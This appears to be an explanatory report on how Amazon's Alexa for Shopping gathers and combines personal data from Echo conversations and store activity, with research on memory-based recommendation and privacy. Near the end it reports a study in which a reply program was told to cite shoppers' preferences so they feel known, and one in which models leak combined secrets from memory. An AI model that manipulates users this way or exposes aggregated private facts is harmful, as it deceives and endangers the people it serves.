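# Personal data and personalization in Amazon's Alexa for Shopping

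## What Alexa for Shopping is and what it joined together

Alexa for Shopping is the AI assistant in Amazon's online store. It answers questions about products, compares them, tracks prices, fills carts and can place orders, and it adapts its answers to the data Amazon holds about the signed-in customer. Amazon launched it in the United States on 13 May 2026 by merging two earlier assistants: Rufus, the store's chatbot, and Alexa+, the version of the Alexa voice assistant that runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

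In its launch announcement, Amazon illustrated the merger with the example of a school science fair project. A parent discusses ideas with Alexa on an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, and chooses a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent opens the Amazon Shopping app and asks for supplies for "my science fair project that we talked about". The app suggests volcano supplies.

Amazon has used customers' records to recommend products for many years, beginning with books. In the science-fair story, the detail came from a parent who was at home talking about school, not shopping, to a device that also plays music and turns off the lights. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* includes a shorter version of the story that Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of conversational shopping, gave reporters. The catch, which the article also reports, is that this personalization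 depends on Amazon keeping shopping and conversation history across devices.

Both versions come from Amazon, so they show what the company intends but not how reliably it works. The science fair is an easy case because the parent refers to the earlier conversation. In another example from the announcement, a shopper types that a dishwasher is flashing error code E07 and gets advice for a Bosch machine, because the shopper once researched detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher with Alexa+ on an Echo Show (the Echo with a screen). This shopper doesn't mention the earlier conversation and might not guess that it had shaped the answer.

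### Rufus and Alexa+

Amazon released Rufus in its store as a beta in February 2024 and opened it to all US customers on 12 July that year, according to a timeline by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Rufus began as a product expert, trained on the store's catalogue, customer reviews, shoppers' questions and answers, and material from the web. Alexa+ followed in February 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), and a year later Amazon made it free for US members of Prime, its paid subscription. People use Alexa+ on Echo devices, in the Alexa app and on Alexa.com to control smart-home devices, make reservations, manage family calendars, ask general questions and buy things.

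By 2026 the two overlapped a good deal. "They have two assistants that seemingly can do similar things," the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas said in Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*, adding that it made sense to have only one. The same article found the new assistant very similar to Rufus in practice. Amazon had already been testing or gradually releasing most of the new assistant's features. The most visible change was that shoppers could now ask questions in the main search bar instead of having to tap a chat icon first.

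The merger that produced Alexa for Shopping connected what people say to Alexa with what they do in Amazon's store, so it matters more for personal data than the look of the app suggests. Someone who opened the app in May could reasonably have taken the merger for a change of name, and Amazon sometimes describes it that way. According to a note on Amazon's older page about Rufus, the company renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" on 13 May.

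The assistant runs in the Amazon Shopping app, on Amazon's website and on Echo Show. It is free to any US customer who signs in to an Amazon account, and it doesn't require a Prime membership, an Echo or the Alexa app. For a customer who has never used Alexa elsewhere, the assistant can draw only on their activity in the store. Requests unrelated to shopping, such as turning on a lamp, go to Alexa+ in the Alexa app or on Alexa.com.

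### The steps to a shared memory

Amazon built up the assistant's personalization over about six months. On 18 November 2025 it announced that Rufus now had "account memory". Rufus would draw on each customer's shopping activity and on details the customer had mentioned in chat. Amazon's examples were sons aged five and eight who love sports, a golden retriever that sheds, and a preference for organic produce. If the dog's owner asked about a robot vacuum cleaner, Rufus's answer would cover how the vacuum handles pet hair. Customers could also ask Rufus what information it had stored about them and correct that information in chat.

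In the same post, Amazon promised that the memory would extend "in the coming months" to activity on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible, its e-book, video and audiobook services. When it launched Alexa for Shopping in May, Amazon said the assistant used customers' preferences, shopping history and conversations, but did not say whether the memory now included activity from those three services.

On 22 April 2026 Vanessa Hung, who runs the consultancy Online Seller Solutions, published screenshots of a Rufus prompt that asked shoppers for personal details directly. Headed "Tell us about you", it had an empty text box with no categories or tick-boxes, and invited shoppers to describe their style, hobbies, family or pets (PPC Land, 2026). Amazon stated on the same screen that it would also save helpful information as people shopped or chatted "with Rufus or Alexa". The screenshots appeared three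 weeks before the merger, so Amazon was apparently already gathering details from both assistants together before it gave them one name.

Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping* describes the merged product as "one AI assistant with shared memory and personalized preferences". The memory covers conversations on Amazon's website and in its app, on Echo devices, on Alexa.com, in the Alexa app, and on Fire tablets and Fire TV. It belongs to the logged-in profile.

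Amazon says that conversations and preferences "flow in both directions" between Alexa and the store. Something said to an Echo affects what the shopping app suggests, and conversations, browsing and purchases in the store inform Alexa's answers elsewhere. In Amazon's example, a shopper finds a laptop in the app, thinks it too expensive and sets a price alert. A few days later, an Echo announces that the price has dropped, and the shopper tells Alexa to buy it. This means that an Echo in the kitchen can announce something the shopper searched for privately on a phone.

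Amazon describes this only in general terms. It doesn't explain in the announcement or on the help page which remarks in a conversation the system saves, or how long it keeps using a saved detail. The phrase "flow in both directions" indicates that the store and Alexa now share information from shoppers, but not that everything said in one will be available in the other.

### Stated, observed and inferred data

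The details in that memory are of different kinds, and it helps to have names for them.

**Stated data** is what a person tells Amazon directly. In a guide to its personalization settings, Amazon gives the example of a shopper who tells the assistant about a cat's favorite foods and then sees treats in those flavors.

**Observed data** is the record of what a person does, such as placing orders, searching and viewing pages. For example, if a shopper saves gardening tools or seeds to a shopping list, Amazon may suggest soil nutrients or companion plants to go with them, even though the shopper has not mentioned having a garden.

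**Inferred data** is what Amazon's systems conclude from the other two. If someone regularly buys non-dairy milk, Amazon may start recommending other non-dairy groceries. Its guess that this person wants to avoid dairy in general could be wrong even if the order history is accurate, for instance if the milk is for a lodger.

Amazon's help page about data collection groups personal information differently, by how Amazon gets it, into what customers provide, what Amazon collects automatically, and what comes from other sources. It has no category for the conclusions Amazon reaches afterwards, which are the hardest for a shopper to anticipate.

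Real cases can involve both stated and inferred data. The owner of the flashing dishwasher may have stated the brand while asking about detergent, but it is an inference that the shopper owns the machine and still has it in the kitchen. The volcano is also stated data, though the parent mentioned it to get help with homework, not to inform a shop. With a voice assistant in the house, what people have "told Amazon" includes much more than what they typed into forms, though they tend to think only of the forms.

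### Where it is available, and what changed in the autumn

By December 2026 Alexa for Shopping had spread well beyond the United States, but unevenly. In September Amazon opened a beta to selected customers in the United Arab Emirates. That version answers questions and compares products, and Amazon plans to add closer personalization and a connection with Alexa devices later, according to its press release. A version of Alexa for Shopping may therefore not have a shared memory.

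Several countries followed on 12 November. *Alexa für Shopping* (Hesse, 2026) reported that the assistant launched in Germany and Austria free of charge, with no need for Prime or an Echo, and that it draws on past orders, personal preferences and conversations with Alexa+, an arrangement similar or identical to the American one. *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) described a launch there on the same day and the same terms of access. In Japan, Amazon gave Rufus the new name, though the evidence here is a machine-written news summary, *Amazon renames shopping AI in Japan* (AiSeek, 2026), which presents the change as a rebranding. This list may well be incomplete, since Rufus's price-history feature had also reached customers in Britain and India by May.

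Amazon counted more than 300 million customers for Rufus in 2025. In its September press release, it reported over 350 million worldwide for the preceding twelve months. It raised that figure to more than 400 million with its third-quarter results at the end of October, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Interactions had grown 570% in a year.

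These are Amazon's own counts and need careful reading. The twelve months before October 2026 include half a year when the product was still Rufus, and Amazon's current feature guide treats the two as one product, dating Alexa for Shopping from February 2024. The September release also doesn't define a user, so someone who asked a single question in a year may count the same as someone who talks to the assistant daily. Moving the assistant into the main search bar made it much easier to ask that single question. The 400 million figure measures how many people have used the assistant at all, and is little guide to how many have a detailed memory attached to their account.

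Amazon also added new features in the autumn. Tom's Guide published *Amazon just added 100+ new ways to use Alexa for Shopping* on 29 October, the day Amazon updated its own guide. Amazon says the assistant can now handle "more than 100 everyday actions", including editing shopping lists and gift registries, skipping a recurring delivery, tracing a refund and looking into an unrecognized charge. Some of this was not new, since Rufus could already help with billing questions and explain refunds in November 2025. *Alexa for Shopping* (Schock, 2026), written for German readers, notes that the new actions were only for US customers.

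Amazon announced no change to the shared memory or its sources along with these actions, but they give people reason to discuss more subjects with the assistant. People can now handle a baby registry or a disputed charge through conversation instead of menus and forms, and Amazon lists conversations with Alexa for Shopping among the things it personalizes from. The guide does not specify whether Amazon treats a billing query the same way as a chat about cat food.

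*You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* (Tate, 2026) reported that Amazon also began inviting some US customers to shop by text message in early November. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026), customers must first accept Amazon's terms and link a phone number, and can then send written requests or photos.

The clearest additions to the data itself came from new, optional hardware. On 15 October, Amazon (2026) introduced two new recorders under its Bee brand, one to wear and one that attaches to a phone, which turn everyday conversations into summaries and reminders. Amazon says that Bee deletes the audio after processing it. Owners can connect Bee to Alexa+, and separately to Amazon.com, which may then recommend products they mentioned in conversation. Amazon says these recommendations appear on the store's homepage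 and in Bee's own apps, but does not say whether Alexa for Shopping can use them. Amazon also added a version of the Echo Studio speaker with a built-in camera, on sale since 28 October. Amazon (2026) says that Alexa can recognize a cereal box held up to the camera and help to reorder it.

### What falls to the shopper

Amazon has not put the controls over all this in one place, so shoppers who want to manage it have several separate tasks. They first need to know which sources feed the assistant and decide what to tell it, which now includes deciding what to say aloud near an Echo. They can view and edit the information Amazon uses for personalization, including wrong details, on an account page called About You. To delete a conversation, they have to use a different page, Review Alexa History. Limiting Amazon's use of the same data for other purposes, such as advertising, is a further task.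 Shoppers may also have legal rights that go beyond these settings, depending on where they live.

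## What data it uses and how a detail becomes a recommendation

Amazon has not published a single complete list of the data sources Alexa for Shopping uses. It names some in its explanations of shopping recommendations, others in its explanations of Alexa, and a few only in a report that European law requires it to file.

Amazon's guide to personalization settings lists five sources of data for the store: the customer's purchase history, searches, items saved to Lists, product reviews, and conversations with Alexa for Shopping. Amazon counts details from the shopping history among the most useful because they come "directly from your choices". Amazon (2026) gave a longer list in March, when it told the European Commission how it profiles customers of its European store. That list adds account details, pages viewed, returns, what people watch on Prime Video or read on Kindle, and technical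 data from their devices.

Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* is the main document on the data Alexa uses. It covers the voice assistant as a whole, so it may list data sources that Alexa for Shopping doesn't use.

The About You page shows some of the data Amazon infers about customers. According to Loupia (2026), in *A les fesses plates*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, Amazon concluded that one American customer had a flat bottom and that another had married a man with thin legs.

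### The sources Amazon names

| Source | Kind of data | Named for | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Observed | Shopping | Amazon's personalization guide; Amazon's European report |
| Searches in the store | Observed | Shopping | Amazon's personalization guide; Amazon's European report |
| Items saved to Lists | Observed | Shopping | Amazon's personalization guide; Amazon's European report |
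| Reviews the customer wrote | Stated | Shopping | Amazon's personalization guide |
| Chats with Alexa for Shopping | Stated | Shopping | Amazon's personalization guide |
| Details added to About You | Stated | Shopping | Amazon's personalization guide |
| Conversations with Alexa on an Echo | Stated | Shopping | Amazon's launch announcement; Amazon's personalization guide |
| Pages and products viewed | Observed | Shopping | Amazon's launch announcement; Amazon's European report |
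| Returns | Observed | Shopping, in Europe | Amazon's European report |
| Use of Prime Video and Kindle | Observed | Shopping, in Europe | Amazon's European report |
| Name, address and payment details | Stated | Shopping, in Europe | Amazon's European report |
| Device settings and identifiers | Observed | Shopping, in Europe | Amazon's European report |
| Likely interest in new kinds of product | Inferred | Shopping, in Europe | Amazon's European report |
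| Personal traits shown on About You | Inferred | Shopping | Loupia's article |
| Voice recordings, transcripts and typed requests | Stated | Alexa in general | Amazon's Alexa FAQs |
| Notes the customer asks Alexa to remember | Stated | Alexa in general | Amazon's Alexa FAQs |
| Calendars | Stated | Alexa in general | Amazon's Alexa FAQs |
| Emails | Stated, sometimes by other people | Alexa in general | Amazon's Alexa FAQs |
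| Attachments, such as documents and photos | Stated, sometimes by other people | Alexa in general | Amazon's Alexa FAQs |
| Linked accounts with other companies | Depends on the account | Alexa in general | Amazon's Alexa FAQs |
| Songs played on Amazon Music | Observed | Alexa in general | Amazon's Alexa FAQs |

Some of these labels are debatable. In Europe, Amazon classes a wish list as something customers actively provide. But saving an item is also an action, and it doesn't show why the customer saved it. A list of baby clothes could belong to a parent, an aunt or a colleague organizing a collection. A review is formally an opinion about a product, but it can also include personal details, such as "fits my wide feet" or "my mother uses it since her operation".

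The rows for Alexa in general are harder to interpret. Amazon says it uses notes, calendars, emails, attachments and linked accounts to "personalize and improve your experience and our services", and the store is one of its services. That wording would allow Amazon to base shopping recommendations on a calendar entry, but it doesn't show that Amazon does so.

One example in Amazon's launch announcement suggests that notes do reach the store. A customer asks Alexa on an Echo to remember that a nephew turns five on 29 July. A couple of weeks before the birthday, the customer asks for gift ideas in the Amazon Shopping app, and the assistant suggests building sets and action figures that suit the child's age and will arrive in time. People create notes in Alexa+ by asking Alexa to remember something, using a feature called Remember This. Amazon doesn't say that this birthday is a Remember This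 note, but it probably is, though Alexa could have saved it as a reminder or calendar entry instead.

I expect email to worry people more, and Amazon gives no shopping example for it. A customer can forward a message to Alexa, which extracts the text and stores it along with the message. In the example Amazon does give, someone shares a meatball recipe and later asks about Italian cuisine, and Alexa may mention the recipe. No one outside Amazon knows whether the same recipe could lead the store to suggest a meat grinder.

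Amazon's US help page on data collection lists information from other sources, but it includes no promise to keep that information out of recommendations. Amazon told the European Commission that it uses no personal data from third parties to personalize what customers see in its European store. Amazon could collect such data and still keep to that statement, because a company can use data for one purpose, such as checking addresses, without using it for recommendations.

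### How speech becomes data

Amazon's Alexa FAQs describe most of the steps a spoken remark goes through before Amazon can use it. The Echo itself compares the sounds in the room with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, which is "Alexa" unless the owner has picked another. By default, it stores no audio and sends none to Amazon until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button.

Once the Echo detects the wake word, it shows a light or plays a sound and starts streaming audio to Amazon's cloud, where more powerful computers check the audio for the word again. If they don't find it, Alexa stops processing the audio and ends the stream. Otherwise, Amazon turns the request into text, which Alexa uses to work out what the person wants.

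The second check runs only on audio that has already left the house, so it can shorten accidental recordings but not prevent them. Amazon calls an accidental activation a "false wake", which might happen when someone says the name Alex or a television character says "Alexa". The resulting audio can appear among the customer's saved recordings. In its answer about false wakes, Amazon doesn't explain whether a remark recorded this way can become a saved detail that affects shopping.

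When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people ask another question without repeating the wake word. The mode stays on if they later leave Alexa+, unless they switch it off. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark for a follow-up question, for example when someone asks a question, hears the answer and then speaks to another person in the room. This could happen when a couple asks about a product and then discusses whether to buy it.

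Transcripts can also be wrong. Amazon employs people to review what it calls an extremely small sample of interactions. In Amazon's example, they might find that Alexa heard a request for the weather in Austin as one for Boston. A misheard brand or allergy could similarly lead to a wrong shopping answer.

Speaking to the shopping app is simpler. According to Amazon's *About Voice Shopping*, the customer taps a microphone icon, and their words appear as text while they speak. Amazon then handles the text as if the customer had typed it. It deletes the recording after processing the request but keeps the transcript. The app's voice feature doesn't use a wake word, so a television can't activate it.

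### Following the dishwasher brand

Amazon's dishwasher example is useful for tracing a single detail because the shopper mentions the brand only once. Amazon documents the beginning and end of the process much better than the middle.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On an Echo Show, a shopper researches detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher | Documented in the launch announcement |
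| 2 | Amazon receives the audio and makes a transcript | Documented for spoken Alexa requests in general |
| 3 | The system saves the fact that this customer owns a Bosch dishwasher | Amazon documents the result; the method is a reconstruction |
| 4 | The shopper types into the app's search bar that the dishwasher is flashing E07 | Documented in the launch announcement |
| 5 | The search software recognizes a question and passes it to the assistant | Documented in the launch announcement |
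| 6 | The assistant looks up the brand | Reconstruction |
| 7 | The assistant explains that the code signals a drying problem and suggests fixes | Documented in the launch announcement |

At step 3, Amazon says only that the assistant "has learned what type of dishwasher you own". Most likely, a language model reads the conversation and writes a short fact, which the system stores separately. In the Alexa FAQs, Amazon says that after a customer deletes a transcript, it may still keep information the customer provided so that Alexa can remember preferences. This supports the idea of separate storage, since Amazon could hardly keep that information if the transcript were the only copy. But the assistant might also search old conversations when a new question arrives, and nothing Amazon has published rules out a mixture of both methods.

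The best evidence for step 6 is a November 2025 post in which Amazon's engineers explained how Rufus obtained a customer's order history. When a question is clearly about past orders, the system sends the history to the language model with the question. In other cases, the model itself calls a software tool to fetch the history when it needs more information. Either method would work for the dishwasher. The system could attach a short summary of the customer to every question, or the model could look up "dishwasher" when it has an error code but no brand.

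Between steps 1 and 3, the system also has to assume that the shopper owns the machine, though people also buy detergent for their parents and for holiday rentals. If the assumption is wrong, the assistant explains a Bosch error code to someone with a different machine. *Shopping Companion* (2026), a set of tests for AI shopping agents with long-term memory, warns that mistakes about preferences can carry over from one stage of a decision to the next. Here, the wrong brand could lead to a wrong diagnosis and then to a useless spare part. It is safer to check which make the advice is for before acting on it.

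### Rules and models in Amazon's report to the European Commission

Amazon can use a customer's records to choose suggested products for the homepage, without a conversation. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to describe how they profile consumers, which here means using personal data to predict what someone might want. In its report of 5 March 2026, Amazon told the European Commission that it uses two techniques, "rules-based" and "model-based" profiling.

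In rules-based profiling, Amazon shows certain content to customers who meet conditions it has set in advance. The report's example is a row of products on the homepage with a title such as "Based on your purchase trends", which a customer might see after buying a certain number of products in one category within a certain time. Amazon doesn't give the numbers. In an invented example, customers who have bought dog food three times in 90 days would see dog products they haven't looked at before.

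Model-based profiling uses a statistical model instead of a fixed condition. Amazon feeds the model signals such as past purchases and the last item viewed, and the model estimates what the customer is most likely to want to see. The store can then display those types of product when the customer opens a page. In the report's example, the model uses the books someone has bought and read to estimate the probability that they will buy a currently popular book.

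If a rule produced a recommendation, Amazon could in principle explain it by pointing to the three bags of dog food that triggered it. A model weighs many signals together, so there may be no single purchase that explains the recommendation, and removing one order from consideration might not change it.

Amazon also distinguishes profiling from simpler personalization, such as showing a customer products related to their wish list or items that other people often buy with the product on the screen. Customers who opt out of profiling will therefore still see suggestions that seem chosen for them.

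It is unclear how much of this applies to Alexa for Shopping in the United States. The report covers the European store and predates the assistant's American launch by two months and its German launch by eight. Its list of data does not mention conversations with Alexa. European law also requires Amazon to ask for consent before combining store data with data from its other services, a requirement that may not apply elsewhere.

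The biggest discrepancy is in inferred data. Amazon told the Commission that, to personalize the European store, it infers only which new types of product or service a customer might like. The remarks about bodies and husbands that Loupia described go well beyond that, but they come from a page that Amazon launched in the United States in May, after filing the report. The two techniques therefore probably describe fairly well how the American store picks products for its homepage, but the report is a poor guide to what Amazon now infers about American customers.

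### What Amazon's engineers have published

Alexa for Shopping runs on more than one language model. In November 2025, Amazon said that Rufus used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom shopping model. Software called a router picks among them for each question to balance answer quality against speed.

According to the engineers, requests such as planning a camping trip or choosing a present for one's mother require a model that can reason over several steps and look things up, while a smaller, faster model can answer "what is the wattage on this drill?" Amazon started with only its custom model because most of the ready-made models it tried did badly on shopping questions. It added the others when it wanted Rufus to do more complicated work.

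This suggests that personal details matter more for some questions, such as what to buy one's mother, than for others, such as the drill's wattage. The engineers wrote their account six months before the merger, and Amazon may have changed the models since.

*COSMO* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older Amazon system that infers what shoppers intend from what they search for and buy. In the paper's main example, people search for shoes for pregnant women and buy slip-resistant ones. Their searches don't mention slip resistance, but the pattern suggests that pregnant women need it.

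Yu and colleagues began with about 3.1 million pairs of products that customers had bought together, and 1.9 million searches paired with the purchases that followed. They had large language models write an explanation for each pair. Many explanations were worthless, such as that customers bought two products together "because they like them". After filtering out the obvious failures, the team had people judge 30,000 of the rest. The judges found that 35% of the explanations for searches gave a typical reason for buying the product. Only 9% of the explanations for products bought together did so, mostly because the models explained only one of the two products.

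The team used these judgments to train software that filtered the remaining explanations, and to train a smaller language model that produced better ones. The result was a network of 29 million links between products, searches and intentions. Some links connect a product with a type of person, such as cat owners, daycare workers or pregnant women.

Amazon then used COSMO to suggest ways of narrowing a search. Someone who types "camping" might see air mattresses, then camping air mattresses, then ones for lakeside or mountain trips. In a trial over several months on about 10% of Amazon's US traffic, sales rose by 0.7%, and customers used these navigation suggestions 8% more.

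COSMO learns from the behavior of millions of shoppers and doesn't build a profile of any one of them. A shopper with no history could see the same camping suggestions. A system could easily apply COSMO's links to one person's orders and guess that a buyer of slip-resistant shoes is pregnant, but the guess could be wrong, because waiters buy them too. Yu and colleagues don't describe doing this, and they don't connect COSMO with Rufus.

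The COSMO paper describes a test on individual shopping sessions that did not identify the shoppers. A program received the sequence of searches and products from a visit of up to 20 minutes and had to predict the next product. For electronics, the correct product was among its first ten guesses 74.2% of the time with COSMO's explanations, against 70.1% for the best existing method. On a stricter measure that rewards putting the right product near the top, COSMO did slightly worse than two of its rivals. A few minutes of browsing evidently help a lot in predicting what someone will click next, even without long-term memory.

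### How much a shopper's history improves the ranking

Amazon told the European Commission that it collects no metrics on the impact of the profiling behind its personalized content. Researchers have measured this impact in other systems, sometimes with public data from Amazon's store.

The most relevant experiment is in *MemRerank*, by Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026). They took shopping requests that other researchers had derived from five-star Amazon reviews and matched each one with the same reviewer's earlier purchases. A search program retrieved 100 candidate products for each request, and a language model ranked them. They tested whether the product the person had reviewed would rank higher if the model was given information about the person's past purchases.

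Their score is the mean reciprocal rank. A request earns 1 point if the right product comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on down to tenth place, and nothing after that. The researchers averaged the points over all requests and multiplied by 100:

| What the language model received | Electronics | Beauty and personal care | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 9.08 | 4.33 | 6.71 |
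| The request and a raw list of past purchases | 10.05 | 4.25 | 7.15 |
| The request and a short summary of preferences | 11.25 | 4.75 | 8.00 |

The short summary, written by a model the team had trained for the job, improved the average score by 19% compared with no memory. The raw purchase list improved it by 7% but made the ranking slightly worse for beauty products. All the scores are low, partly because the search program found the right product among its 100 candidates for only about a third of requests, and the researchers scored the rest as zero.

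Purchases from unrelated departments helped with electronics, where a taste for a certain brand or price range may carry over. For beauty products, the score fell from 4.75 to 3.74 when the summary included them. An assistant with more data about a shopper may therefore not always recommend better, since past purchases of garden tools and dog food may only confuse it when the shopper wants a face cream. The experiment doesn't show how Amazon's own system handles such data, and its requests, which were derived from glowing reviews, are tidier than what people type.

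Commercial systems show gains of a similar order. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used a language model to infer customers' likely interests and added these to an existing model that ranks products. The ranking model became 4.4% better at placing items a customer chose above items they passed over, and its mean reciprocal rank improved by 4.8%. Human reviewers judged 70.7% of the interests inferred from search queries to be highly personalized and 6.8% not personalized at all.

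Shopify, whose software runs other businesses' online stores, tested its search after removing a language model that finds and helps rank products. The quality score fell by 7.7% for personalized searches and 6.5% across the whole evaluation, according to *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026).

These are modest improvements to rankings that already worked. They would be worth a lot of money to a large store, but an individual shopper might not notice them. The system got better at predicting what people choose, but the results don't measure whether those choices were good for them.

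Even with better predictions, a system still has to guess why people buy things. Shopping records show what people did "without directly explaining their preferences or needs", according to *BehaviorMem* (2026). The paper's system turns such records into a memory that distinguishes explicit facts from inferred characteristics, and long-term interests from short-term ones. Amazon hasn't said whether its shared memory makes the same distinctions. If it doesn't, recommendations could rely as much on a guess about a customer's diet as on a diet the customer described.

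An answer can also sound more personal than it is. *Personalization Matters* (2026) describes an experimental shopping assistant in which one program recommends products and another writes the reply. The researchers instructed the second program to mention preferences from the shopper's past reviews so that the shopper would feel that the assistant knew them. A phrase like "since you love breathable fabrics" therefore shows that a system has the detail, but not that the detail changed which products it picked.

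### Do saved details change ordinary search results?

When Vanessa Hung published her screenshots of the "Tell us about you" prompt in April, she also claimed, according to PPC Land (2026), that Amazon now compares every product with the shopper's identity as well as with the search. Two people who type "storage bins" would get different results if one had told Rufus "I have three kids and a small apartment" and the other "I run a minimalist home office".

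If that is right, a sentence someone types once into a chat window will affect every later search. But PPC Land reported no test of the claim. The screenshots show that Amazon uses the details to improve "personalization and shopping recommendations", which is vaguer. The article says in some places that the profile filters every search and in others that it influences rankings inside Rufus. Hung and the other consultants it quotes advise sellers, who have a reason to want advice when there is a new ranking system.

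Amazon's own statements give the claim some support. In November 2025, Amazon said that Rufus considers remembered details "while generating answers and product search results", and that it would put organic tomatoes first for a customer who prefers organic produce. These "search results" could be products shown in the chat or the ordinary results page. Amazon also says in its personalization guide that customers could already edit their browsing history "to customize their search results". Observed data therefore seems to affect ordinary search, but it is unclear whether stated details do too.

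Personalized ranking is practical. *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Personalized Product Search with Query-aware Refinement* (2025) tested it on a live search system with around a billion daily users. Ranking ten products took an average of only 22 microseconds, and the personal score was one of several factors in the final order. Amazon could do the same, but this isn't evidence that it does. Amalytix, a company that writes for Amazon sellers, is more careful about this than Hung, noting that an Amazon paper on AI shopping research doesn't reveal how Alexa for Shopping ranks products.

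Questions typed into the search bar go to the assistant, so a shopper might mistake a personalized answer for personalized search results. For example, Amazon says that if someone who lives in a small apartment asks how a regular coffee machine differs from a cold brew machine, the assistant may take the apartment into account and suggest a compact model. In that case, the apartment affects the assistant's answer but not the search results.

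Two accounts and some patience would be enough for a first test:

1. Open two new Amazon accounts with the same ZIP code and no Prime membership or Alexa devices. Use the same type of device and browser for both, since location and device data can affect what Amazon shows.
2. Choose ten searches that the saved detail ought to affect, such as "storage bins" and "rug", and ten that it shouldn't, such as "AAA batteries". Use keywords, never questions.
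3. Run each search on both accounts at the same time on several days, without clicking on any product. Leave out the sponsored results and any AI overview, and count how many of the first 20 products the two accounts have in common.
4. On one account, save "I have three kids and a small apartment", and check that it appears on About You. Leave the other account blank. Repeat the searches over several days.
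5. Remove the detail from the first account, save it on the second, and repeat the searches once more.

The test would support Hung's claim if, for example, the accounts shared 18 of 20 products for "storage bins" at the start and only 12 after step 4, while the results for batteries stayed the same. The support would be stronger if the extra products on the first account were toy boxes and stackable bins. Step 5 guards against coincidence, because Amazon tests new features on only some customers, as it did with COSMO, so two accounts can differ for reasons unrelated to the detail. If the detail is responsible, the toy boxes should move to the second account when the detail does.

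If nothing changes, a weaker form of the claim could still be true. Amazon might give saved details weight only when a customer's orders support them, or the effect might be too small to see without dozens of accounts. Asking for storage bins in the chat window on both accounts would then be a useful test. If the chat suggestions differ while the ordinary results stay the same, the saved detail is affecting the assistant's recommendations but has no visible effect on keyword search.

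## Deciding what to tell it in a shared home

People ask an Echo in the kitchen questions they would not type into an online store, such as how long morning sickness lasts, when the day's fast ends, or how late the rent can be. Because the Echo and the store share a memory, what someone says in the kitchen can resurface in the store, and private searches in the store can resurface in the kitchen. Anyone deciding what to tell the assistant therefore has to consider what both Amazon and the rest of the household could learn. Some precautions that limit what one of them learns reveal more to the other.

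### Why it matters where someone said it

The main argument against joining home conversations with shopping records comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity". *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. Both gathering a fact and passing it on have to be appropriate to that setting. A patient expects a doctor to mention a rash to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer, because telling the employer would break the norms under which the patient revealed it.

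In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) argues that people care less about restricting information than about "ensuring that it flows appropriately". Her theory, contextual integrity, doesn't equate privacy with secrecy or even with control. Nissenbaum (2007) points to the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples of this idea that existed long before the theory had a name.

The parent in Amazon's volcano story wanted the store to use the conversation about homework. Suppose the same parent had asked an Echo about a child's trouble with reading, and the store had then suggested workbooks for dyslexia. No information would have left Amazon, but on Nissenbaum's account this could still violate privacy, because the parent shared the information to get advice about a child and the store used it to sell something.

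Alexa can also share information outside Amazon. In its Alexa FAQs, Amazon gives the example of a customer who asks a music skill, an add-on that another company may run, for a vacation playlist. Alexa may pass along details from the customer's earlier discussions about snorkeling gear and beach destinations. Few people would object to sharing vacation plans, but they might not want Alexa to pass on details of a divorce.

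The theory is harder to apply to an Echo than to a doctor's office, because there are no settled norms for a device that plays the radio, helps with homework and sells products. Someone who bought the speaker from a retailer might expect it to sell them things, but a visitor who asks it a question probably doesn't.

### Harmless facts that add up

A second objection is that facts can become sensitive when combined. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 invented cases to test this in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one, a user gives an assistant the date of an appointment and, in another conversation, a booking code. A public directory that comes up later shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. Together, the three reveal where and when the user is going for counseling. In another case, facts combine in the same way to reveal a repayment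 plan for overdue rent.

The researchers then gave a language model an ordinary task, such as writing a message to change a payment date, and told it not to volunteer private facts. They supplied past conversations through six memory systems. Depending on the system, the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When it received every conversation in full, the figure was 22.9%.

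The model was small and the tasks weren't shopping, so Alexa's rate could be very different. But the problem Yang and colleagues describe applies to any long-term memory. A system can't recognize the appointment date as sensitive when it saves it, because its records don't yet contain the code and the directory entry. The researchers also found that removing shared names and other links between records could change whether the model stated the secret, even when every fact remained. An Amazon account is a strong link of this kind because it connects a question asked in the kitchen and an order placed on a phone to the same customer.

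Buying ginger sweets and a larger bra and asking which cheeses to avoid could suggest pregnancy. Halal stock cubes and a daily question about sunset could suggest a religion, and a switch to cheaper brands after asking an Echo about payday loans could suggest money trouble. Amazon hasn't said whether its systems draw such conclusions, but About You has included remarks about customers' bodies, so the conclusions they draw aren't limited to subjects like kitchen appliances. *Shopping Companion* recommends that shopping assistants avoid inferring sensitive traits unless the user clearly intends it.

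### What people gain from one memory

Without a memory shared between shopping and other conversations with Alexa, people have to repeat themselves. Someone with a nut allergy who has discussed recipes with Alexa would have to mention the allergy again when shopping for snacks, and might forget to. The allergy is health information, but it is also among the most useful details for a food shop to have. Keeping shopping separate from other conversations would protect that information but also keep the shop from using it.

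Research supports the claim that memory makes assistants more useful. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the model declined all or part of the task in 53% of its answers when it had no history, but in 10% or fewer with any of the six memory systems. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included 100 questions that an assistant could answer well only by using something it had saved. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 18 models, failed to use the relevant details fully on 2% of them, while the median failure rate was 16.5%.

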